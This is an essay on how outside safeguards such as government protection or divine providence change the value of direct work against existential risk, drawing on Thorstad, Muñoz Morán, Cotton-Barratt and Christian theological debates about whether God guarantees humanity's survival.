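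Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall this far, and asks how growing wisdom is supposed to reduce it. Greater international unity would give governments more reason to protect humanity, because they would count the interests of everyone on Earth. But many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting them would enlarge the group each government cares about by at most a factor of 20, which is much less than the argument requires.

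He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk can rise for several centuries and then fall towards zero. But in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction fear new technologies. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also direct them towards Earth. And the result depends on societies spending the right amount on safety, but each country would prefer others to pay.

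Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 over the next century, a tiny part of the total risk he estimates. A pathogen could travel between planets, and a few colonists on Mars probably would not stop a hostile AI that controlled Earth. Thorstad accepts that a civilisation spread over many light years might be safer, but spreading that far would take many millennia.

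His paper does not assess the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period, for instance by putting one actor in control of every other risk, because it raises too many questions to cover in the space. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog considers this route the most important. He thinks there is a real chance that very advanced AI would nearly eliminate extinction risk for billions of years. A commenter pointed out that the case for direct work then depends on a dangerous technology also being able to remove nearly all other danger, and that people who doubt this will find the case less attractive.

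### How likely a vast future has to be

Bentham's Bulldog does not claim that such a future is likely. If there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that humanity survives long enough to achieve it, direct work is worth about a hundredth of what it would be if safety were assured. He thinks this discount hardly matters when estimates of the number of future people run as high as 10^52. If that number has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected population is 10^48, and cutting the risk by 10^−20 adds 10^28 expected lives. He also thinks a civilisation that lasted only 10,000 years could create vast numbers of happy digital minds, in which case even a single century could be worth an astronomical amount.

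In *Rule high stakes in, not out*, Chappell makes the general point that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation (quoted in Thorstad 2025, *Epistemics (Part 10)*). The model above supports this. If someone gives a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of one in 100 million, that possibility alone makes a 10% cut worth 16,000 centuries. In the other 99% of cases, the simple model makes it worth a tenth of one century.

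Thorstad replies that the 1% needs an argument. The version of the time of perils that supports such huge values claims that risk is very high now, that it will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and that it will then stay low for a million years or more. He does not think it obvious that these claims together deserve a probability near 1%, or even near 10^−15. Anyone can invent other scenarios with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they exclude each other. He also warns against assigning 1% repeatedly, since giving 1% to the time of perils, 1% to a huge population and 1% to the relevant moral theory divides the value by a million.

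In the comments, Chappell replied that his post was about how expected value works and that the 1% was only illustrative. The paper he was criticising had called the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive", which is not enough to rule out high stakes. He also thought endless carols were far less credible than a safe future.

Chappell is right about the logic. In the example above, the possibility of a safe future contributes more than the simple model does unless its probability is below about one in 16 million. Thorstad gives good reasons to think the drop in risk is unproven, and perhaps unlikely, but his objections do not seem strong enough to justify a probability that low, particularly as he leaves out the argument from AI. Estimates that also assume 10^52 people are easier to doubt.

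Mogensen explores an argument that could justify very long odds. Its premise is that people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. Suppose 10 billion people live through the time of perils. If humanity then dies out, with 100 billion people having lived in total, one person in ten was alive during that period. If humanity survives and 100 trillion people live, only one in 10,000 was. Being alive now is therefore a thousand times more likely if the future is short, so on this reasoning someone who was 95% confident of a long future should drop to about 1.9%.

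The penalty grows in proportion to the number of future people, so it would offset the extra stakes almost exactly. Bentham's Bulldog distrusts arguments in which probability falls in proportion as value rises, because even a small chance that the argument is wrong restores the huge expected value. Mogensen notes that very few people accept the older Doomsday Argument that his version derives from, though he thinks his avoids its main flaw. He says one could also avoid the conclusion by being much less confident that people today can affect the long-run future, but that would lower the value of direct work too.

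### When a discount of half matters

Whether a partial safeguard matters depends largely on the size of the stakes, which is disputed. At the most favourable end of its highest risk estimate, the $250 billion biosecurity programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life, making it 800 times as cost-effective as global health at $100. If that estimate does not already account for the safeguard, an s of 0.5 reduces the ratio to 400, which does not change which ranks higher.

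With Thorstad's allowance for other risks, the cost is $50 and the programme's lead over global health is only 2 to 1. An s of 0.5 then produces a tie, and anything higher puts global health ahead. If the programme also reduces risk only in this century, it costs $250 and is behind even without the discount for outside help. So the discount changes the ranking only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the stakes are modest and the work is about as cost-effective as the alternative.

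Modest stakes alone do not make existential-risk work a lower priority than global health. On the simple model, with a billion lives per century and 20% risk, the donor's one-in-100,000 reduction is worth 50,000 lives. That is still more than a thousand times what she could achieve through global health, because the example assumes that her money would buy an unusually large reduction in risk.

These comparisons cover only help in the present century and treat the stakes as known. Someone who maximises expected value and thinks the simple model is probably right, but gives a 1% chance to a vast future, should use the average of the two values, weighted by probability. The vast future will dominate that average, so a discount of half will again not change her priorities.

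### The worlds that direct work saves

MacAskill and Trammell argue that badly run worlds may be less worth saving. In an earlier forum post, *Which World Gets Saved*, Trammell argued more generally that the future saved may be better or worse depending on which catastrophe the work prevents.

Trammell's main example is about human violence. People may become steadily more peaceful, or they may always return to war and torture. An asteroid could strike either kind of world, so preventing an impact saves an average one, but preventing nuclear war mostly saves violent ones. If violent worlds have bad enough futures, he says, the chance that war would end them works like a fuse that cuts the power before the house burns down. Someone might then support asteroid defence and oppose work against nuclear war, even if she thinks the future will be good on average.

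Commenters questioned how much one can learn from a near-catastrophe. Many disasters would be accidents, which reveal little about how violent people are, and Trammell agreed that this might leave little difference between nuclear and asteroid work. Another commenter noted that one leader's decision to start a war is weak evidence about people in general, especially if circumstances can change how they behave. Someone else reported often using this kind of reasoning to compare projects but was not sure it had ever led to a useful conclusion.

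Trammell does not discuss outside safeguards, so applying his argument to them is an inference. Direct work makes the difference only when other help would have failed. If governments would have provided that help, its failure suggests a badly run world. Suppose two worlds are equally likely and face the same initial risk. In the well-run world, outside safeguards have a 0.9 chance of success and the future is worth 10^16 good lives. In the badly run one, they have a 0.1 chance and the future is worth 10^15. Direct work is nine times as likely to be decisive in the badly run world. Across both worlds, the expected value of direct work is about 35% of the estimate from multiplying the average chance of failure by the average value of the future.

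For someone who accepts Bostrom's numbers, losing two thirds of the value is still trivial. But suppose the badly run world's future contains so much suffering that it is as bad as 2 × 10^15 good lives would be good. Although the average future is still worth 4 × 10^15 good lives, direct work would then do harm in expectation, because it would so often save the bad world. Outside help can therefore matter even when the stakes are astronomical, if it saves most of the good worlds and leaves direct work to save the bad ones.

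This inference depends on help failing for reasons connected with how good the future would be. If a government failed because a disaster moved too fast, we would learn little about the society that would have followed. With divine help, the inference depends on why God would hold back.

### Very small probabilities

Some people reject the argument from the size of the future because they do not accept what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that tiny chances of enormous benefits should decide what to do. In Pascal's Mugging, a familiar example, a stranger demands money and promises an astronomical reward in return. Chappell is inclined to assign such promises a lower probability the larger the reward, but he finds the astronomical stakes in existential risk much more credible.

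Others would ignore any probability below a threshold. Thorstad mentions thresholds of around 10^−5 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10^−6 from the mathematician Émile Borel and 5 × 10^−16 from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Bostrom's 10^−8 exceeds only Monton's threshold. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people sensibly wear helmets to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that society can affect the far future with much higher probability. They suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Thorstad thinks the relevant probability could still fall below even Monton's threshold once it accounts for doubts about the time of perils, the level of present risk and the correct moral theory.

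If we ignore probabilities below some threshold, a partial safeguard could matter more than its proportional discount suggests. If Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of one in 100,000 omits a source of help with an s of 0.5, the true figure is one in 200,000, which is below Condorcet's threshold. He would then ignore the benefit, however large the future might be. The result also depends on whether we judge a single donation or the whole programme. At the same rate, a $100,000 donation has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting the catastrophe, which is below Borel's threshold even before any discount, though the $1 billion programme it belongs to is above it.

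## The view that safeguards can make direct work more valuable

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses two cases to explain why a long time of perils makes direct work less valuable. In the first, a woman has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend, but can expect a long and happy life if she survives it. She should spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. In the second, the same daily risk lasts all year. She will almost certainly die before the year ends whatever she does about the weekend, so she would do better to spend the money on enjoying the days she has. The weekend is equally dangerous in both cases, but surviving it is worth more in the first because the danger then ends.

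An outside safeguard can also reduce later danger. Someone who expects God to protect humanity through the coming millennia, or governments to control dangerous technologies by 2200, thinks humanity will have a long future if it survives this century. This gives her a reason to value that survival more than someone who expects no help.

Thorstad draws a related conclusion about public debate in a blog summary of *High risk, low reward*. People who want more direct work usually argue that existential risk is high, and their critics reply that it is low. He thinks that, unless they say more, each side's argument may support the other's conclusion, because high risk strongly reduces the value of mitigation and low risk strongly increases it. In his simple model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv whatever the risk, where v is the value of one century, but cutting it by a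 fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v if every century has a 20% risk, and 0.5v, a hundred times as much, if every century has a 0.2% risk.

Outside safeguards can make direct work more valuable if they lower risk in later centuries, because only that risk shortens the future that direct work protects. Safeguards that lower risk this century leave less risk for direct work to remove.

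### When the help comes

The results below extend Thorstad's simple model to outside safeguards, which he does not discuss. Suppose each century has a risk r before outside help, and a safeguard of strength s lowers this to r(1 − s) in the centuries when it works. Direct work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The value of the work is the extra chance of surviving this century multiplied by the value of surviving it. Without outside help, the value of surviving is v/r.

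If the safeguard works only this century, the extra chance of survival from direct work falls from fr to fr(1 − s). Surviving is still worth v/r, so direct work is worth f(1 − s)v. If the safeguard works only in later centuries, the extra chance stays at fr, but surviving is now worth v/[r(1 − s)], so direct work is worth fv/(1 − s). If the safeguard works in every century, both changes happen and cancel, so direct work is still worth fv.

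| When the safeguard works | Value of direct work | With f = 0.1, s = 0.5 | With f = 0.1, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| This century only | f(1 − s)v | 0.05v | 0.01v |
| Later centuries only | fv/(1 − s) | 0.2v | 1v |
| Every century | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Many people expect some help in both periods, but not equally strong. If help has strength a this century and b in every later century, direct work is worth fv(1 − a)/(1 − b). Someone who thinks institutions are learning from experience might set a at 0.5 and b at 0.9. With f at 0.1, direct work is then worth 0.5v, five times as much as with no help. Someone who thinks governments can cope with today's dangers but will fall behind as technology advances might reverse the two figures, which makes direct work worth 0.02v.

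Roser claims that a Christian should be somewhat less concerned about existential risk than an atheist. Under the model, this does not follow if God protects humanity equally well in every century. The Christian would expect her work to remove less risk than an atheist would, but she would also expect the future it saves to last longer. To justify milder concern, she would have to expect more protection now than later, or attach little value to the extra future people. Roser could attach little value to them, since he holds that Christians have no duty to bring as many people as possible into existence.

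### How long the help lasts and how sure it is

These results assume that every century is equally valuable, that nothing of value follows extinction, and that the risk before any help is the same in every century. They also assume that direct work affects only this century's risk, and that a later safeguard starts next century and works equally well forever.

That last assumption matters a lot. Suppose r is 20%, f is 10%, and the safeguard halves the risk in later centuries. If the safeguard lasts for one century, direct work is worth 0.11v, barely more than the 0.1v without help. If it lasts for ten centuries, direct work is worth about 0.17v, and only a permanent safeguard gives the full 0.2v. Delay also reduces the gain. A permanent safeguard that starts after ten dangerous centuries, counting this one, raises the value to only about 0.11v, because humanity will probably not survive long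 enough to benefit from it.

Uncertainty about the helper can make direct work more valuable. The helper's average strength is all that matters over a single century, but not over many. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a helper with a strength of 0.99 will protect humanity in all later centuries, and a 50% chance that no help will come. Direct work is worth 10v in the first case and 0.1v in the second, for an average of about 5v. Using the average strength of 0.495 would give only 0.2v. Someone who doubts that later help exists can therefore still have a strong reason to do direct work now, if she thinks any such help would be very reliable.

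If help is certain in every century (s = 1), there is no risk for direct work to reduce, so its value is zero, although the table shows a constant 0.1v for every lower value of s. The value drops suddenly because the simple model lets the future go on for ever. If the future can last at most T centuries, the value of direct work is fv multiplied by the chance that humanity would otherwise die out before the limit. With a limit of a million years and a starting risk of 20% a century, that chance is close to 100% at s = 0.5, so direct work is still worth about 0.1v. At s = 0.9999, the chance is about 18% and direct work is worth 0.018v. A believer who is extremely confident of permanent protection should therefore discount the value of direct work.

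The result for help in every century also depends on f being the cut in risk before outside help. A project might instead target dangers that the safeguard would miss, such as disasters too sudden for governments to stop. If it lowers the risk remaining after help by one percentage point, it is worth 0.05v when that remaining risk is 20% in every century, and 0.1v when a permanent safeguard has reduced it to 10%.

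### Futures that grow or shrink

The cancellation in the every-century case depends on each century having the same value. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report by Muñoz Morán at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the simple model to other patterns of growth, including value that rises with the square or the cube of time. Other researchers have used cubic growth to represent expansion into space. Muñoz Morán considers it quite optimistic, since it makes the next century worth eight times as much as this one and the century after that 27 times as much.

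The results below apply the three cases to these patterns, again with r at 20%, f at 10% and s at 0.5. The first row adds a shrinking future, in which each century is worth half as much as the one before, perhaps because the population keeps falling.

| Value of successive centuries | No safeguard | This century only | Later centuries only | Every century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each century | 0.033v | 0.017v | 0.036v | 0.018v |
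| Stays constant | 0.1v | 0.05v | 0.2v | 0.1v |
| Grows linearly | 0.5v | 0.25v | 2v | 1v |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5v | 2.25v | 38v | 19v |
| Grows with the cube of time | 60.5v | 30.3v | 1,082v | 541v |

Help that comes only this century halves the value of direct work in every row. Help that comes in every century leaves that value unchanged only if the future is constant. In a growing future, it makes direct work two to nine times as valuable, because more of the value lies in distant centuries that humanity would otherwise be unlikely to reach. In the shrinking future, it removes almost half the value of direct work, close to the ordinary discount.

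People who count only those alive today are at the far end of this scale. They do not care how long humanity lasts after this century, so for them later help does not offset the discount. Their disagreement with people who expect help to make direct work more valuable is mostly about how much the distant future counts, and the two groups could agree completely about how likely God or governments are to act.

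### Muñoz Morán's yearly models

Muñoz Morán calculates risk and value year by year, because a century is too long a unit for judging a law that the next government might repeal. He also varies the persistence of direct work, meaning how long its effect lasts. In one example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, or about 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for five years is then worth 28.6 years of a world like today's, assuming the universe lasts 10,000 years. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% a year permanently, the same work would be worth about 2.5 years.

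His full set of 20 scenarios combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of value. The figures below are for work that cuts the risk by 0.01% of its original level for one year. They are measured in years of the world as it was in 2023, which he describes as roughly 8 billion people each living an average of 0.85 years in full health.

| Pattern of value | Risk stays constant | Risk falls after a time of perils | Increase from the fall in risk |
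|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 18 times |
| Linear | 0.00055 | 0.18 | 330 times |
| Quadratic | 0.005 | 36 | 7,300 times |
| Cubic | 0.067 | 10,900 | 160,000 times |
| Growth up to a cap | 36 | 1,720 | 48 times |

With constant value, the work saves the equivalent of about 680,000 healthy years of life if risk never falls and about 12 million if it does. This increase agrees with the three-case result in both direction and size. The rates in his worked example correspond to a later safeguard with a strength of about 0.955, which would make direct work about 22 times as valuable if the safeguard started at once. The increase in the table is slightly smaller because people must first survive the dangerous century.

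A risk of 0.01% a year is still too high for humanity to have much chance of reaching the vast futures that Bostrom describes. It gives humanity only about four chances in 10^44 of surviving another million years. If the later risk were one in a million a year, the increase with constant value would be about 1,800 times. The figures in the table therefore depend on how good the later safeguard is, as well as on whether there is one.

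In other scenarios, the later protection can lapse. Muñoz Morán calls a period of unusually high risk a great filter, and treats the time of perils as the special case in which humanity faces only one. He reports that a second filter lowers the value of direct work by about 25%, although the loss is nearer 18% in his figures for a one-year cut with constant value. A single lapse reduces the value only a little because people will probably survive it, but repeated lapses would reduce it much more. If each filter had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving ten would be about 11%.

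In his results, gradual improvement adds little to the value of reducing risk. When risk declines exponentially towards a floor, cutting it for one year is worth only 5% more than under constant risk, assuming constant value. This figure depends on how quickly risk declines and how low the floor is, and he warns that his estimates for this pattern can mislead. But it suggests that someone who expects institutions to improve slowly should not assume the large increases in the table.

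The increase in value also depends on how long the effect of direct work lasts. With constant value, the fall in risk makes direct work 18 times as valuable if its effect lasts one year, but only seven times as valuable if it lasts 500. Long-lasting work would protect people in later centuries, but this adds little if those centuries are already safe. Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of much direct work last longer than 50 years, because politics and technology change. If he is right, the larger increase is usually the relevant one, although the same doubt applies to political safeguards that people expect to last.

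Muñoz Morán also raises the case of work that somebody else would have done later. Suppose a programme starts now and lowers risk for ten years, but without it another group would have started an identical programme in the fifth year. If that group does something unrelated instead, the first programme adds four years of protection at the beginning and loses four at the end. With constant risk, that leaves almost no net benefit. If the dangerous period were about to end, the early years would be worth much more than the late ones. He leaves how to treat such cases to future work.

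Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* emphasises in its summary that direct work has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which makes many assumptions. It also says that a minuscule credence in one scenario will not overshadow the others, because all 20 give finite values. That rules out domination by an infinite value, but Chappell's point about a small chance of very high stakes still applies. A 1% chance of cubic growth after a time of perils adds 109 years to the expected value of the one-year cut, while a 99% chance of constant risk and constant value adds about 0.0001 years. If we average in this way, most of the value of direct work comes from the possibility of strong later safeguards.

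### Three layers of defence

A safeguard can also work at a different stage of the same catastrophe, as in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' model of prevention, response and resilience. If terrorists wanted to release an engineered virus, restricting access to dangerous information might prevent the attack. Early detection and plans that officials could carry out quickly would help with the response. If both failed, resilience would depend on people in isolated, self-sufficient communities, who might still survive.

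Suppose there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe starts, a 20% chance that it then becomes global and a 5% chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. The chance of extinction is 10% × 20% × 5% = 0.1%. Halving any one of these three probabilities lowers it to 0.05%.

People choosing between layers should therefore compare proportional changes. Suppose the same money could cut either the second figure from 20% to 15% or the third from 5% to 2.5%. The first option removes twice as many percentage points, but it lowers the chance of extinction only to 0.075%, while the second lowers it to 0.05%.

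Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that all three layers usually deserve substantial investment, because the cheapest improvements in a layer run out as people spend more on it, and eventually another layer offers a better return. This argument applies to large budgets. A small donor's money may run out before that happens, in which case she should give it all to the layer with the best return.

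One layer can also do little against some dangers. A large asteroid that caused a catastrophe would almost certainly cause a global one, so trying to contain the damage after impact would probably waste money. It would be better to seek ways to deflect asteroids and to secure food supplies for survivors. Existing outside safeguards can also make a layer less attractive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Nick Beckstead's argument that new disaster shelters would add only limited resilience, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some.

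### Whether earlier layers deserve more

One objection is that this advice gives too little weight to prevention and response, because they also protect people from disasters that would not cause extinction. In the example, halving the chance of failure in each layer has these effects:

| | Any catastrophe | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Better prevention | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
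| Better response | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Better resilience | 10% | 2% | 0.05% |

Better prevention does everything that better response does, and also stops smaller catastrophes. How much that extra benefit matters depends on the value of surviving the century. Suppose a global catastrophe short of extinction would kill a billion people. Halving the chance of a global catastrophe then saves about 9.5 million lives in expectation, apart from any effect on extinction. If surviving the century is worth five billion lives, as in the simple model with a billion lives per century and a 20% risk, the reduction in extinction risk is worth only 2.5 million. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, it is worth five trillion, and the 9.5 million hardly affects the choice between prevention and response.

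A stronger version of the objection claims that earlier layers deserve higher priority even for the sake of the long-term future. It assumes that saving a life matters more when fewer people are left, since each survivor then contributes more to recovery. But the most severe catastrophes are also the least likely. Suppose a life saved after the population has fallen a thousandfold matters 1,000 times as much as one saved in a minor catastrophe, but such a fall is 3,000 times less likely. Preparing for the fall is then worth a third as much, per life that people could save, as preparing for the minor catastrophe.

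The objection depends on how quickly catastrophes become less likely as they get larger, and records of past wars or epidemics may be a poor guide to that. A new technology could kill everyone in a way that has no counterpart among smaller disasters. It also seems odd to estimate the value of preventing extinction from the lives saved at each level of population loss when one could estimate the chance of extinction directly. The objection gives society as a whole a good reason to favour prevention and response, but it gives someone concerned only with extinction a weaker reason to neglect resilience.

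Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a global catastrophe could weaken humanity's defences so much that a second one soon afterwards would cause extinction, even if neither would have done so alone. Preventing the first would then reduce extinction risk by more than the multiplication suggests, which gives some further support to work on the earlier layers.

### What a strong outside layer changes

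When the layers' failure rates are multiplied, other protection reduces the amount of risk that direct work removes, although people sometimes use the idea of several layers to argue that this work remains just as important. Suppose an outside safeguard with a strength of 0.9 adds a fourth layer to the example. The chance of extinction falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and halving the failure rate of any original layer now removes 0.005 percentage points of risk instead of 0.05. The relative value of work on the three original layers is unchanged, so a large foundation should still divide its extinction budget among them. But relative to bed nets, each of these projects is a tenth as effective as before, at least if the value of surviving stays the same.

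How an outside safeguard changes the value of direct work depends on how long the safeguard lasts. If it works only this century, direct work loses nine tenths of its value. If it works in every century and each century is equally valuable, the longer future makes up for the whole loss. If it works in every century and the value of each century grows linearly, direct work becomes ten times as valuable as it was without the safeguard.

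People who can create such a lasting safeguard themselves may do even more good. In the simple model with a 20% risk, halving the risk in every century is worth 5v, while a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v. Thorstad doubts that anyone can make a safeguard last that long, since institutions founded today would have to survive, or produce successors, for millions of years. In *High risk, low reward* he allows that they might last several centuries, but on the simple model even removing all risk from the next ten centuries would be worth only 10v.

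## Trust in divine providence

God would be able to protect humanity permanently, even if human institutions cannot. Christians have long trusted in providence, God's care for and government of the world. Some also think God has promised that humanity will survive until Christ returns. If they are right, s is 1 for extinction, the only value at which direct work can achieve nothing under the formula.

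### The case for a guarantee

God's promise after the flood in Genesis covers only floods, but a reader could take it as a sign that God does not intend to let humanity die out at all.

Peter McLaughlin, a former Catholic, made a broader argument in comments on the EA Forum. Most Christians profess, in the Nicene and Apostles' Creeds, that Christ will return to judge the living and the dead. McLaughlin inferred that some people must still be living when Christ returns. He also cited Paul's statement that those left alive will join the dead to meet the Lord, and Jesus's promise that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his church. In McLaughlin's view, if scripture's promises of protection mean anything, they must at least cover the species that God made in his own image.

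Even on this reading, the promise requires only that some people be alive when Christ returns. They need not be numerous or living well. A pandemic that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000, which is enough to keep the promise. Existential risk also includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and the creeds do not rule that out. A Christian could therefore set s at 1 for extinction and much lower for a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

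### Whether a guarantee leaves anything to do

Ozy Brennan, in *Christians and effective altruism*, asks whether work against extinction would have zero counterfactual impact if God will definitely not let humanity go extinct. Brennan, who does not believe in God, was reviewing *All the Lives You Can Change* (2026), an introduction to effective altruism for Christians. Roser wrote the book with David Zhang and J. D. Bauman, according to New Books Network.

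David Wohlever Sánchez replies in *Christianity & Existential Risk* that if God's complete control made it pointless to prevent extinction, it would also make it pointless to fight poverty, which the Bible plainly tells Christians to do. This is a good answer to someone who relies on God's control in general, since she should expect as much help for the poor as for humanity's survival. But it doesn't answer someone who relies on a specific promise that humanity will survive, because God has not promised that nobody will die of malaria, and people die of it every day.

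Roser, Zhang and Bauman reply that nobody knows how God would save humanity. He may do it through people, as he worked through Mary's obedience and Judas's treachery in the Bible. A Christian could therefore reasonably conclude that God is calling her to prevent extinction, even if she trusts that it may never happen.

Brennan thinks this reply saves existential-risk work "at the cost of effective altruism itself". Effective altruists usually advise against becoming a doctor in a rich country if the only aim is to save lives, because one more doctor there makes relatively little difference. But God might have chosen a particular doctor as his tool for performing amputations. If that possibility justifies work with no counterfactual impact, it can justify almost any work and leaves no way to compare causes. Brennan also finds the book inconsistent, because it suggests that strategy for saving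 souls on a large scale may be more God's job than ours, even though God could use people as his tools for that too.

The book also cites the theologian N. T. Wright, who thinks God's new creation will fulfil people's efforts to build a better world rather than replace them. Brennan accepts that many Christians believe this, but doesn't see why it favours preventing great-power war over distributing malaria nets, since the new creation will have neither war nor malaria.

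Brennan's inference holds only if God would save humanity whatever people did. An outcome can be certain and still depend on people's work. In the thread where McLaughlin posted, another commenter described being certain of finishing a comment while writing it. The certainty was well founded because the commenter was going to do the writing, without which there would have been no comment. Similarly, God might foresee that a research group will stop a pandemic that nothing else would have stopped, and tell people that humanity will survive. Survival would then be certain, but s would be zero.

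A promise seems stronger than a prediction, though, because someone who makes a promise can be expected to find another way to keep it if the first fails. In the book of Esther, Mordecai tells Esther that if she stays silent, deliverance for the Jews will come from somewhere else, but she and her father's family will perish. On this account, Esther's choice doesn't affect whether her people survive, but she still has strong reasons to act. The chapter of *All the Lives You Can Change* on careers and long-term impact takes its title, "For Such a Time as This", from the same verse, as a *Book Club* announcement shows. A calling like Esther's can give a Christian a reason to do the work that God assigns her, but not a reason to think that this work does more good than distributing bed nets.

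Brennan thinks a Christian who accepts the guarantee should worry less about whether there is a future and more about how good it is. Such a Christian might try to prevent bad values from becoming permanent, keep people from gradually losing power to AI systems, save money to donate in later centuries, or help to preserve the church. In MacAskill's terms, her figure for Surviving is close to 100%, so most of what she can still improve is Flourishing. But Brennan adds that if God also ensures that the future will be good, there is much less reason to try to shape it.

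Christian beliefs might change p as well as s. Brennan suggests that it would be easier to give AI systems good goals if morality is a fact about the universe rather than about human minds. A Catholic commenter doubted this and tended to think of superintelligent AI as a possible Antichrist.

### Whether the end of history is a safety net

McLaughlin was responding to Peter Wyg, a Catholic priest. Wyg's *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk* (2022) argues that Christians have wrongly presumed that humanity is guaranteed to last until an appointed end. Wyg trained in electronic engineering and was working on a doctorate in theology at Durham University when he wrote the essay.

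Wyg thinks trust was the right attitude to the future as long as no generation could do much to affect humanity's long-term survival. Because people have had atomic bombs since 1945, he argues, trust must now coexist with the knowledge that human choices could end that future. Christians already do this in their own lives, trusting God while knowing that sensible choices help them live longer. Wyg points out that Jesus first sent his disciples out with no bag or money, but told them to take a purse and a bag once their mission became more demanding.

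Wyg's essay relies mainly on an argument by the theologian Christopher Hays and his collaborators that God has not fixed the date of the end and that it depends partly on what people do. Some early Christian writers had similar ideas. Justin Martyr wrote that God was delaying the world's destruction for the sake of Christians, and Tertullian prayed for the end to be delayed. Wyg infers that if people have a part in God's plan, they can also fail in it, as an individual can fail to live out a vocation. He rejects the idea that the end of the world is "history's safety net" for man-made disasters, and argues that when people fail, they should not assume that Christ will return just in time to make the end of humanity coincide with the end of creation.

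McLaughlin objected that this contradicted the creeds. Wyg still believes that Christ will return, which on McLaughlin's reading requires living people for him to judge. The commenter who had been certain of finishing a comment then suggested that prophecies come true through what people freely do. McLaughlin answered that providence means more than this. According to the Catholic catechism, God sustains every creature at every moment and enables it to act. If humanity destroyed itself before Christ's return, God would not have acted as Christians believe he does, so they could not blame human choices alone.

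Wyg replied that individuals can fail to live up to God's hopes for their salvation despite providence, and that he was extending this freedom to the species. He noted that people with deep faith still look both ways before crossing the street. Theologians have many proposals for reconciling providence with individual failure, which made him optimistic that they could reconcile it with extinction too.

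McLaughlin thought the two cases were different. Scripture teaches that some individuals will not be saved, so theologians have to explain how that can be true, but it does not teach that humanity might die out before Christ's return, and several passages seem to say the opposite. He compared the case to Judas, whose betrayal Christ had foretold, but did not think the parallel was exact. He concluded that Wyg's main problem was scriptural rather than philosophical, and the exchange ended there.

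McLaughlin's objection seems strong. Hays's view, as Wyg presents it, allows human conduct to change the date of Christ's return, but this does not imply that Christ might return to an empty world. Still, a Christian can accept McLaughlin's reading without concluding that direct work is useless, because God could keep the promise in two ways. Suppose an engineered pathogen is about to kill the last survivors. God could stop the pathogen and let history continue, or Christ could return at that moment and end it. If God would choose the second, preventing the pandemic would make history longer.

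Christians may disagree about how much a longer history is worth. Brennan argues that for Christians the end of humanity as we know it begins a world of infinite goodness, so it is not the loss that secular people fear. Wyg values the time before that end, when more people could accept the gospel and the church could discover new forms of prayer, music and theology. If people who live later can also enter the world to come, a longer history may let more people share in it, though on McLaughlin's reading of scripture some of them would not be saved.

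The Second Coming could also shorten the future that direct work protects. A video from the YouTube channel Apologetics Squared argues that Christians should still spend something on future people, because only someone who knew when the end was coming could sensibly spend everything now. It also gives a more speculative argument based on how long the wait might be. About 2,000 years have passed since Jesus's lifetime, and if there is an even chance that the wait is at least half over, the median date for his return is about AD 4000.

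We can extend this estimate by assuming that the fraction of the wait already completed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that history lasts at least another t years is then 2,000/(2,000 + t), which is about 67% for a thousand years and 0.2% for a million. If we ignore everything beyond a million years, the average remaining time is about 12,400 years, much more than the five centuries of value in Thorstad's model with a 20% risk per century. A Christian who reasons this way should consider Bostrom's billion-year future unlikely, but she still has a long future to protect.

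### Riedener's duty of due care

In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), the philosopher Stefan Riedener draws on the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas to defend work against extinction without relying on a calculation of its benefits. He concentrates on cases where people cause their own extinction before any non-human intelligence has taken their place.

Aquinas thought that God's plan for people shows in their natural inclinations, including the inclination to have children. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue, and it would fail in that duty completely and permanently if it went extinct. Extinction through our own technology would also be a sin of pride, because people would have overestimated their control over what they had built and made a vast decision about life and death that belongs to God. It would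 destroy the only physical creatures that bear God's image. These arguments do not depend on an exact estimate of how many people will ever live, so Thorstad's criticisms of such estimates barely affect them.

Riedener then asks whether providence removes the need to act, and compares extinction with road accidents. Even if every accident accords with God's will, Christians should stop at red lights, respect speed limits and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. Belief in providence may comfort them, or help them trust that God will reward their diligence. But people cannot know why God allows one accident and prevents another, so they cannot use God's reasons to decide which precautions to skip. Riedener sees no reason to treat extinction differently.

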